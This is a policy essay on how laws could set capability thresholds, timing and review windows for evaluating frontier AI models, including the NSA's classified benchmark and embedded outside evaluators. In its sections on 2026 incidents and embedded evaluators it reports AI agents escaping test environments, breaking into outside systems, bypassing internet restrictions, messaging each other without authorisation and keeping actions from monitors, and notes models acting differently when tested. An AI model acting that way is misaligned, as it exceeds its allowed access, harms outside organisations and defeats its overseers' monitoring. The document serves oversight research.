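Training compute and company accounts don't show whether a model can break into a bank's network, but a test of the model might. Under a capability threshold, Tern's duties would begin once Tern-3 could attack a well-defended network, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. No compute or size threshold covered Wren's small distilled model, but Wren would have the same duties if its model had the same capability.

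The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds more than any other kind, and presents them as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Compute is easier to measure than capability but is a weaker indicator of danger. A limit on risk itself, like aviation's maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, would address danger more directly, but frontier AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate such a probability.

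However, any trigger based on capability is circular in the same way as Executive Order 14409, because someone has to test Tern-3 to find out whether Tern must submit it for testing.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

The usual way out is to give many models a cheap screening test and fully evaluate only those that score above a set line. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers do something similar with their own models:

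1. They compare the new model with one they have already judged safe to release, mostly using automated benchmarks. This takes days. If the new model scores consistently lower, they can usually stop there.
2. They test for particular skills that experts believe stand between an attacker and serious harm, such as the laboratory skills that a novice lacks. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying.
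3. They simulate much of an attack. For example, biology novices might attempt a harmless version of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without. These studies are so expensive that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

Suppose a government screens 20 models, 4 of which are dangerous. The screen catches 75 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It finds 3 of the dangerous models, misses 1 and flags about 2 of the 16 harmless ones (16 × 0.10 = 1.6). Evaluators then need to fully examine about 5 models instead of 20.

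If screening takes two working days per model and a full evaluation takes three weeks, fully evaluating all 20 models would take 60 weeks of a team's time. Screening them first would take 8 weeks, and the full evaluations that follow would take about 14 more (4.6 × 3), for a total of about 22.

The government saves 38 weeks but misses one dangerous model, whose developer can advertise that it passed a government test. Before the screen, a model picked at random had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The screen clears 15.4 models on average, and a cleared model still has about a 6.5 percent chance of being dangerous (1 / 15.4).

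Lowering the line would catch more dangerous models but also cause more false alarms. If the screen caught 95 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 40 percent of the others, the expected number of misses would fall from 1 to 0.2. The evaluators would fully examine about 10 models, and the whole process would take about 39 weeks. The extra 17 weeks are worth spending if a missed model could help someone start an epidemic, but an office with staff for only 25 weeks of work could not complete the process. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately include too many models at this stage, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

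Someone also has to decide which models to screen. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models. According to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *View*, the White House's vetting would cover only top-tier American products and exempt lower-cost software. The NSA seems to want a broader scope, since its deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A two-day screen makes wide coverage more realistic because even Wren could afford to take part.

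### How hard the evaluators try

A test can only measure the ability that evaluators manage to draw out of a model, a process called elicitation. They can draw out more by giving the model better tools, letting it work for longer, rewriting their instructions or training it further on the task. If they do too little, they may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

Suppose the screen's threshold is a score of 50, and the four dangerous models would score 80, 70, 60 and 54 if evaluators drew out their full ability. Evaluators who draw out 90 percent of it get scores of 72, 63, 54 and 49, so they catch three of the four, as in the example above. Evaluators who draw out only 70 percent get 56, 49, 42 and 38, so they catch one. The harmless models also score lower on the weaker test, so it produces fewer false alarms and may look more accurate.

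Differences this large occur in practice. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The test measured puzzle solving rather than hacking, but the same model scored 37 points higher on the same day with different software.

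UK AISI found a similar effect in simulated attacks on computer networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that letting models generate 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of the gains levelling off. An attacker with enough money could do the same without special skill. A government that caps its tests at 10 million tokens to save time will therefore underestimate what a richer attacker could get from the same model.

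Evaluators therefore cannot keep testing until the score stops rising, because it may not stop. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what a realistic attacker could achieve. If the law is meant to protect banks from a gang that could spend $50,000 on an attack, evaluators should spend at least that much on computation for some of their attempts. They would need a much larger budget to test whether a foreign intelligence service could succeed.

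The Forum also recommends testing versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, like those that developers give CAISI. It suggests leaving a margin below the threshold and treating results as valid for a limited time, because outsiders often find better techniques within months of a release. In the example, evaluators who suspected they were drawing out only 70 percent of a model's ability could lower the line from 50 to 35, though evaluators rarely know the percentage.

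### The levels that developers set

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two main capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working exploits for them without human help.

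In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. It described this as a precaution in the model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

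OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The designation therefore determined who could use which version of Astra but did not prevent its release.

The wording of the August announcement matters for anyone drafting a law because OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the dangerous level, 25 days before it confirmed this. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, a developer can avoid the duty because its tests were too weak to detect the danger. If the duty begins when the developer cannot rule the danger out, a weak test should not exempt the developer, at least if someone outside the company judges whether the test was good enough.

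Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. These findings are compatible because a model could greatly help a skilled team without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. No single test score separates the two levels, so Anthropic's staff had to weigh several kinds of evidence, and a more cautious reader of the same results might have decided that the model had crossed CB-2.

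Developers' frameworks often don't define risk thresholds clearly. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules.

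### The classified benchmark

The American government has a capability threshold of its own, which the NSA's director sets on the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can decline to join the framework but cannot opt out of the benchmark. The NSA can assess any model it can access, and it may not tell the developer the result. If it has only the public version, though, it will test the model with its safeguards on, so a test of the public Astra would mostly measure how well Astra refuses requests.

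Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tailor their models to the test. If Tern knew the questions, it could train Tern-3 to fail them while keeping the rest of its hacking skill. Knowing the passing score would let it stop improving the model's cyber skills just below that score. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that detailed offensive benchmarks could help attackers improve their own systems. Semafor defends the secrecy partly because the government may want to keep what it learns about cyberattack and defence to itself.

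But Tern also can't plan for a threshold it doesn't know. Axios reported that companies wanted to know early whether models still under development were likely to be covered. If the NSA decides that Tern-3 is covered, Tern may not know which tasks the model completed or how close it was to the threshold. It would then be hard for Tern to show that the NSA had made a mistake, or for a rival to show that the NSA had been too lenient with Tern.

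According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, Dean Ball bet that officials were classifying the process to hide that they could not agree on any threshold better than 10^26 operations. The framework that followed in August seems to use no compute figure. But the definition Axios obtained from sources, a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, isn't purely a capability threshold either. An open model could get the highest score on the NSA's benchmark and remain outside the framework. What counts as state-of-the-art also changes as newer models come out. A model that matched the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos a year after Mythos was released might no longer count, although a hospital with old software would be just as exposed to it.

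The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they would be more independent of Tern than of the government.

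The government could publish much of the process without revealing the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that the government should publish the categories of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and how the director decides. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. Examination boards similarly publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret. By mid-October the government had not published this information, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers as unknown to the public.

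The thresholds in use divide the work differently:

| Threshold | Who sets the line | Who measures | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | OpenAI | OpenAI, with outside testers it invites | Invited testers. The public sees what OpenAI publishes |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside testers it invites | Invited testers. The public sees what Anthropic publishes |
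| US classified benchmark | NSA director, after consulting other officials | The government | Officials with clearance. Developers see results "as appropriate" |
| Risk levels under the EU Code | Each signatory, within the Code's requirements | The signatory and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | The EU AI Office |

A developer that sets its own capability threshold has a reason to put it above what its next model can do. The NSA doesn't have this conflict of interest, but fewer people can check its work than can check OpenAI's. The EU's arrangement is the easiest to contest, because the AI Office can ask how a company chose its levels and can run its own tests on the model if the answer is insufficient.

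### What the chosen domain leaves out

Officials can only find the dangers they test for. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the order to Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws two months earlier. The White House responded to the alarm over hacking by introducing a test of hacking ability. If a biology model had caused the alarm in April, the benchmark might well have been about biological viruses.

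| Risk | US classified benchmark | CAISI | UK AISI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models acting outside human control | No | Partly, in its work on agents | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | Not among its listed risks | Studied in its research | Yes |

(A press release from the NSA (2026) refers to NIST's "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is apparently CAISI under a new name.)

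Suppose Tern-3 is mediocre at hacking, excellent at virology and unusually good at persuading people. It would fall below the NSA's threshold, and the order would give officials no reason to look at it again. CAISI would probably notice its skill at virology if Tern voluntarily submitted the model. Only signatories of the EU Code have promised to assess all four risks in the table, and the Code also requires them to look for others.

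The danger from models that act outside their instructions depends on what they tend to do as well as what they can do. A model with moderate hacking skills that breaks into other systems without being asked may be more dangerous than a better hacker that stays within its task. No skill threshold can flag the first model without also flagging the second. Evaluators have to give the model ordinary work that includes some opportunities to misbehave and see what it does.

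Covering more domains creates more work, since each screen adds false alarms. If four independent screens each wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless models, the chance that a harmless model passes all four is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. Of the 16 harmless models in the earlier example, between 5 and 6 would need further evaluation instead of about 2. Evaluators can limit the extra work by fully testing a model only in the domain where it was flagged.

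Even four screens would miss a danger that nobody had thought of. Most of the companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, general tests of reasoning and knowledge can pick up jumps in performance that specialised tests miss. The Forum also suggests that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model's benchmark scores are ordinary. A law could therefore give evaluators some time to explore each model without a fixed list of questions.

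### Staying below the line

If a duty begins at a capability threshold, Tern can most easily avoid it by never running the test. For example, if the law applies once Tern "determines" that a model can help make a biological weapon, Tern can avoid the duty by not hiring a virologist to test the model. President Biden's order had a similar gap, since it initially covered only the results of tests that companies had already run. The remedy is to require a screening test for any model that meets a simple condition, such as a compute threshold or a planned release, and to use the result only to decide what happens next.

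Tern could also start the test and stop early. Suppose Tern-3 scores 47 after a week, and the threshold is 50. Another week of work would cost money and might push the score over the threshold, which would start the three-week full evaluation. Tern's managers have no financial reason to approve the extra week. A rule can take away this choice by specifying the minimum time, tools and computation for each test, or by requiring someone other than the developer to run it.

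Results near the line are uncertain even when everyone is honest. If a model completes about half the tasks in a test of 100, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. A model whose true score is 54 could easily get 48 on one set of tasks and 57 on another. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 2,500 tasks, which is feasible for quiz questions but not for simulated attacks that take a day each.

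Tern could exploit this uncertainty by testing Tern-3 on five different sets of 100 tasks and reporting only the lowest score. If the model's true score is 54, the lowest of the five will be about 48 on average. Even if Tern had to reveal all five scores, it could dispute an unfavourable average by arguing that the tasks were unrealistic. Both problems would be less serious if the law replaced the single threshold with a band. Models scoring below 40 would pass, those above 60 would go to a full evaluation, and those in between would take a longer screening test.

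The Frontier Model Forum describes a further remedy called preregistration, in which evaluators write down their methods, scoring rules and planned analysis before they begin. This would stop Tern from choosing the most convenient score afterwards. The Forum warns that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so a strict plan could force them to finish a bad experiment. Evaluators could instead record each change and the reason for it. Most developers also keep their evaluation teams separate from the teams that build the models. This helps, although both teams still work for a company that wants to release its product.

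A test also becomes less useful as models improve. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) notes that strong models now solve most of the tasks in many hacking tests, and that some tasks involve flaws with published explanations that a model may have read. A threshold of 50 on such a test no longer separates dangerous models from ordinary ones. The security company Irregular has built a replacement, FrontierCyber, which uses real phones, databases and networks with no planted flaws. It ties each evaluation to a dated record of the exact systems and scoring rules to keep scores comparable, and gives credit for partial success so that evaluators can see when a model is approaching a threshold. However, nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved challenge is, so evaluators have to estimate its difficulty and correct the estimate later.

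Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which is one reason to investigate surprisingly low scores as well as high ones.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a more demanding remedy in *Declare and Justify*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophic risk from AI. They point out that a reassuring result depends on at least three assumptions: the evaluators thought of every important threat, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and the evaluators drew out the model's full abilities. They want the law to require developers to publish and defend these assumptions, outside experts to review them, and development to stop if the defence is inadequate.

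Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about misuse by people, because evaluators can compare their own efforts with what a human attacker might do. They see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no human has considered. Taken literally, their rule could therefore halt work on any model that might realistically cause harm on its own, even if no test had found a danger. Legislators who don't want to go that far could still require developers to list their assumptions. If Tern had to disclose that it tested Tern-3 for one week, with 10 million tokens per attempt and no virologist, an official could judge how far to trust a score of 47.

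## Choosing when the evaluation must happen

The law also has to set a time for the test. Even an official who knows how far to trust Tern-3's score of 47 can do little with it if Tern put the model on sale a month ago. Testing early leaves more room to change the model and the plans for it, but gives evaluators less to examine. By the time they can test the finished product, the developer has made most of its decisions.

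### Before and during training

Before training begins there is no model to test, so officials can only judge a plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that companies first notify the government of large training runs and later submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe. The argument would cover the model's expected capabilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Eventually, companies might need a regulator's approval for each run, as they already do for rocket launches.

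At this stage officials can still change the size of the run and the security of the data centre, or stop the run before Tern has paid for it. But they would be relying on a forecast of the model's abilities. If Tern expects a modest improvement in coding and the model turns out to be expert at hacking, officials will have approved the run based on a wrong forecast.

Developers save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, and evaluators can test these while training continues. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that such tests can catch behaviour no longer visible in the finished model. For example, a model might start pursuing a hidden goal and then learn to leave it out of its written reasoning. The paper also cites research on OpenAI's o3, which mentioned being evaluated about 2 percent of the time early in one stage of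 training and more than 20 percent of the time later. An early checkpoint may therefore behave more naturally in a test than the final model does.

Testing a model during training need not delay its launch, but it can't show how capable the finished model will be or how well it will resist misuse once the developer has added filters.

### Before internal use

When Tern is about to start using a model internally, evaluators can check which tools, data and passwords the model's agents will have, and whether Tern's monitoring would detect an agent misusing them. Tern can fix any problem without disappointing a customer. The evaluators can't yet see what employees will ask the model to do, and their findings go out of date as Tern gives the model new tools and tasks.

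A drafter also has to define when internal use begins. Tern must run Tern-3 to test it, and engineers may try it months before the company officially adopts it. Charnock and colleagues count testing as internal use, along with writing code, running experiments and monitoring other models. If the definition covered only ordinary work, Tern could run its most dangerous tests before the duty began.

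### Before release

Before a limited release, evaluators have a nearly finished model and can still influence which customers get it and with which safeguards. Executive Order 14409 places its review at this stage. Evaluators can't yet see how the model will behave when many more people try to misuse it, and its use by a few trusted partners won't provide much evidence of that.

Evaluators can test the finished model with its safeguards before public release. For METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided remote access to the final version, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about its practices. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

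By this point a developer can add a filter or postpone the launch fairly easily, but retraining the model could take months. The evaluation also comes too late to prevent anything the model has already done inside the company. For an open-weight model, this is the last chance to change anything, because nobody can recall the copies that people download. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still withdraw it after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

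### After release

When a developer substantially updates a model, evaluators can compare the new version with one they have already tested, and the developer can go back to the old version if the new one is worse. But a trigger that applies to each update separately misses gradual change. If an update requires a new evaluation only when it raises a hacking score by 10 points or more, Tern could release four updates that each add 3 points, raising the score by 12 without an evaluation. Comparing each update with the last version that evaluators tested would prevent this.

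Some important changes don't involve the model itself. Charnock and colleagues suggest that more computation per answer, new tools, wider permissions for agents or a failed safety control should also trigger a review. Outsiders can't see most of these changes, so the trigger works only if the developer reports them.

After an incident, evaluators can study model behavior that nobody had planned for and recommend repairs, but they can't undo the harm and may get only part of the record. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, although the warning signs had started in May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three investigators, who worked at OpenAI's premises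 for a total of six days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the original plan was two days. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Evaluations at fixed intervals don't depend on a launch or on bad news. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took this approach in a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, whether or not it planned to release them. The weakness of fixed intervals is that new models can appear and be overtaken between evaluations. According to Epoch AI's figures, a model stays at the top of Epoch's capability index for a median of about seven weeks, so about seven models could take and lose the lead between two annual audits of the kind Illinois will require.

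A company that knows the date can also fix or hide problems before the evaluators arrive. Random visits would address this, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may need notice to vet the visitors, prepare secure laptops and arrange interviews. The company could possibly keep the equipment and vetting ready all year and learn the date only on the morning of the visit.

### The incidents of 2026

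Public release is the easiest of these moments to write into law because everyone can see it happen. But several of the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened before release or involved a non-public version of the model.

The Hugging Face break-in took place during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. In July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the company as describing the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release". In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the main model as an internal research model that had not been meant for the public. The difference in wording matters under a release trigger, because evaluators would eventually have seen a pre-release model but might never have seen one that OpenAI planned to keep internal.

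GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR had published its evaluation of the model on June 26, and the model went on general release on July 9, two days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems. The evaluation therefore came before release, as a release trigger would require, at least informally, but it did not prevent the break-in. METR had tested the model remotely and could not see how agents in separate tests would behave together inside OpenAI's own systems, with weaker safeguards than customers get.

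Anthropic's three break-ins also happened during cybersecurity tests, when models reached the internet from badly configured test environments and entered outside organizations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the incidents back to April. Opus 4.7 is a commercial model and Mythos 5 was released only to selected partners, starting in June, but all three models broke in during tests. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar incident at Meta, which became public in August.

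The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and a release trigger would not have applied because there was no finished model.

| Incident | Stage | Was the model public? | Would a release trigger have covered it in time? | Which trigger would have applied? |
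|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, main model | Internal testing, after warning signs in training | No, and OpenAI did not plan to release it | No | Training, or internal use if that includes testing |
| Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal testing | Yes, since July 9 | Yes, but METR's evaluation did not prevent the incident | Internal use if that includes testing |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Internal testing | One commercial model, one for selected partners, one internal | Not the internal model, and possibly not the others | Internal use if that includes testing |
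| OpenAI's September run | Training | No, still in training | No | Training |

Continuous evaluation would have applied to every row, though a trigger that applies is not the same as an evaluator who notices.

An incident trigger could have helped in July if its threshold had been low enough. OpenAI's account dates the first unauthorised message between agents to May 12, and an internal team saw such messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If a law had required OpenAI to report unauthorised internet access as an incident within 15 days, the report would have been due around June 10, a month before the break-in. A rule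 triggered only by harm to another company would have applied too late. Even the stricter rule would have depended on someone at OpenAI recognising what the team had seen, and the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not yet understand it.

These incidents also complicate the case for testing earlier. Most of them happened because a developer was testing for dangerous capabilities, often with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that two external testing partners had also found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test. A law that requires more tests of unfinished models should therefore require someone to check the test environment first, whether it belongs to Tern or to the government.

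### What a release trigger rewards

Keeping a model in-house to avoid a release trigger used to be expensive, because an unreleased model earned nothing. It costs less now that a model can write code and run experiments for its developer. Tern, for example, could keep Tern-3 in-house and use it to build Tern-4, sell a smaller model trained on Tern-3's outputs, and send only that smaller model, the weakest of the three, to the evaluators.

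Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found three weaknesses in how American and European rules treat models that companies use internally. The rules are often unclear about whether they cover internal systems. Compliance checks look at a single point in time, while internal systems keep changing. Regulators also know far less than developers do about which models exist and what they are doing. A law could fix the first weakness with one sentence stating that it covers internal use. Fixing the other two requires repeated access to the company, or at least regular reports such as the summaries that California requires every three months.

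Developers also choose what to call their releases. Tern could call a new model an update to Tern-3, since version numbers have no fixed meaning, or call a launch a preview, much as Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. A law can base the duty to evaluate on who has access to the model instead. If the duty began when anyone outside the company could use the model, a preview for 100 customers would trigger it just as a public launch would. This would remove the reason to call a launch a preview, but give Tern a stronger reason to delay giving any outsider access.

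Timing affects the evaluators too. By the week before a launch, Tern has booked advertising and promised the model to customers, so a bad finding would hurt it more than the same finding in the middle of training. Evaluators who hope to be invited back therefore have more reason to soften a bad finding just before a launch.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside the company don't need to time their tests around a launch date. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and recommend that it run continuously, with access similar to that of the company's own risk staff and a detailed public report at least every quarter. Continuous evaluators could follow a model from its first checkpoint to its latest update and check whether a repair still works a month later. They could still miss a danger that nobody is looking for, and they may become less willing to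 criticise engineers they share an office with. Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' coworkers from outside the company review the findings.

The first trials lasted only three weeks each. In March 2026, one METR employee tested part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, including one that METR thought would be very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one person to OpenAI for a similar exercise. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page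 report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive details from the summary without the evaluators disclosing that it had done so.

In a September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman responded on September 12 by promising that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access as employees, but neither promise is legally binding.

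Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since late 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

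Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks stronger. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators get less. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

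OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. A broader study of the company's monitoring depends on further negotiation.
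- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and may not tell the public what it finds about internal-only models.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training runs, and will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but concludes they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messaging channels, they can speak only to certain people, and none is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements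 in access during his last week, after Altman had promised much more.

OpenAI has reasons to limit access. An evaluator could carry trade secrets to a competitor, and a court could demand the evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest company laptops, waiting periods before evaluators can join a rival, and agreed procedures for legal requests. These measures address the fear of leaks fairly well. They can't remove the chance that evaluators will find something embarrassing, but finding such problems is part of the reason for letting them in.

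Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different triggers. METR's team at Anthropic can follow events as they happen, while most of OpenAI's evaluators have a fixed project and an end date. If agents at OpenAI began misbehaving in an unrelated training run, these four projects would not guarantee that an outsider was watching. Both arrangements are voluntary, because either company could end its own.

### How long the review should last

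A law that requires a test before release must also specify how long the evaluators get. The May draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to a summary by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order allows up to 30. The bill that senators blocked in September would have required 45.

The AI Security Institute's three tiers of testing offer a way to compare these numbers. The first two tiers together take 14 to 28 days, including reporting on the first. The third takes "several weeks", and three weeks is a fairly short interpretation of that. The table shows how many days each window leaves for the third tier. It also shows each window as a share of the seven weeks a leading model typically stays at the top.

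| Review window | Days left for the deepest tests | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 29% |
| 30 days | 2 to 16 | 61% |
| 45 days | 17 to 31 | 92% |
| 90 days | 62 to 76 | 184% |

On these figures, 30 days is never enough for all three tiers, and 45 days is enough only if the early tests go quickly. The institute described its tiers before February 2025, and newer models can work on a single task for much longer, so testing may now take longer. Other evaluators' projects aren't directly comparable because they study more than the model, but they also suggest that a short window may not be enough. METR needed three weeks to test part of one company's monitoring, and Apollo has four months for its project.

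The losses in the third column are why developers care so much about the difference between 14 days and 90, but the column overstates them when every developer has to wait. If they all wait 30 days, Tern's model arrives a month late, but so does the rival that will overtake it, and Tern keeps roughly its seven weeks at the top. Tern loses 61 percent of that time only if it waits alone. If evaluators get a nearly final version, they can also work during the weeks before a launch that developers already spend on their own tests and preparations.

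Most models won't need the deepest tests, so a law could set a 14-day review and extend it to 45 days or more if the first results are worrying. The law should define beforehand which results trigger an extension. Otherwise, developers couldn't plan launch dates, and officials could use extensions to punish companies they disliked. The review period should start only when the evaluators have working access to everything they need, so that a developer that takes ten days to supply a password doesn't shorten the review by ten days.

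### When the evaluators run out of time

Suppose an office has five teams that each work 50 weeks a year, and an evaluation takes one team eight weeks. In a year the office can complete

5 × 50 / 8 = 31.25

or 31 evaluations. If the law covers 40 models a year and lets a developer go ahead when the office misses its deadline, 9 models reach the public unexamined. OpenAI's June framework and the American AI Security Act both allow release after a missed deadline. If the law makes developers wait instead, nobody skips the test, but about 9 models are still waiting at the end of the first year and about 18 at the end of the second.

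Developers don't spread their launches evenly, which creates a worse problem than the annual total shows. To finish eight weeks of work within a 30-day window, the office has to put two teams on each model. It can then examine two models at a time, with one team left over. When three developers announce launches in the same month, one model gets half an evaluation or none. An office that always assigned two teams to each model would complete about 25 evaluations a year instead of 31.

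If developers may release a model when evaluators miss their deadline, a developer that expected a bad result could submit its model in the busiest month of the year and hope that the deadline passed. The models released untested would then include a disproportionate number of dangerous ones. Officials could respond by screening every model quickly and assigning evaluation teams to those with the most worrying results, regardless of submission order. The law could also reduce the benefit of a missed deadline, for example by allowing release only to selected customers until the test is finished. Evaluation delays would then not block a product entirely, and the developer would have a reason to help the evaluators finish.

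Hiring more teams is the more direct solution. Forty evaluations of eight weeks each take 320 team-weeks, so the hypothetical office would need seven teams instead of five. It could also keep five teams and shorten each evaluation to a little over six weeks, but then it would have to decide which tests to drop.

The existing offices are small for the work lawmakers want to give them. According to Transformer, CAISI has about $15 million this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. UK AISI has almost six times as much, which would be just under $90 million, and more than three times CAISI's staff. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most a budget rule allows the bill to authorise, while the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million.

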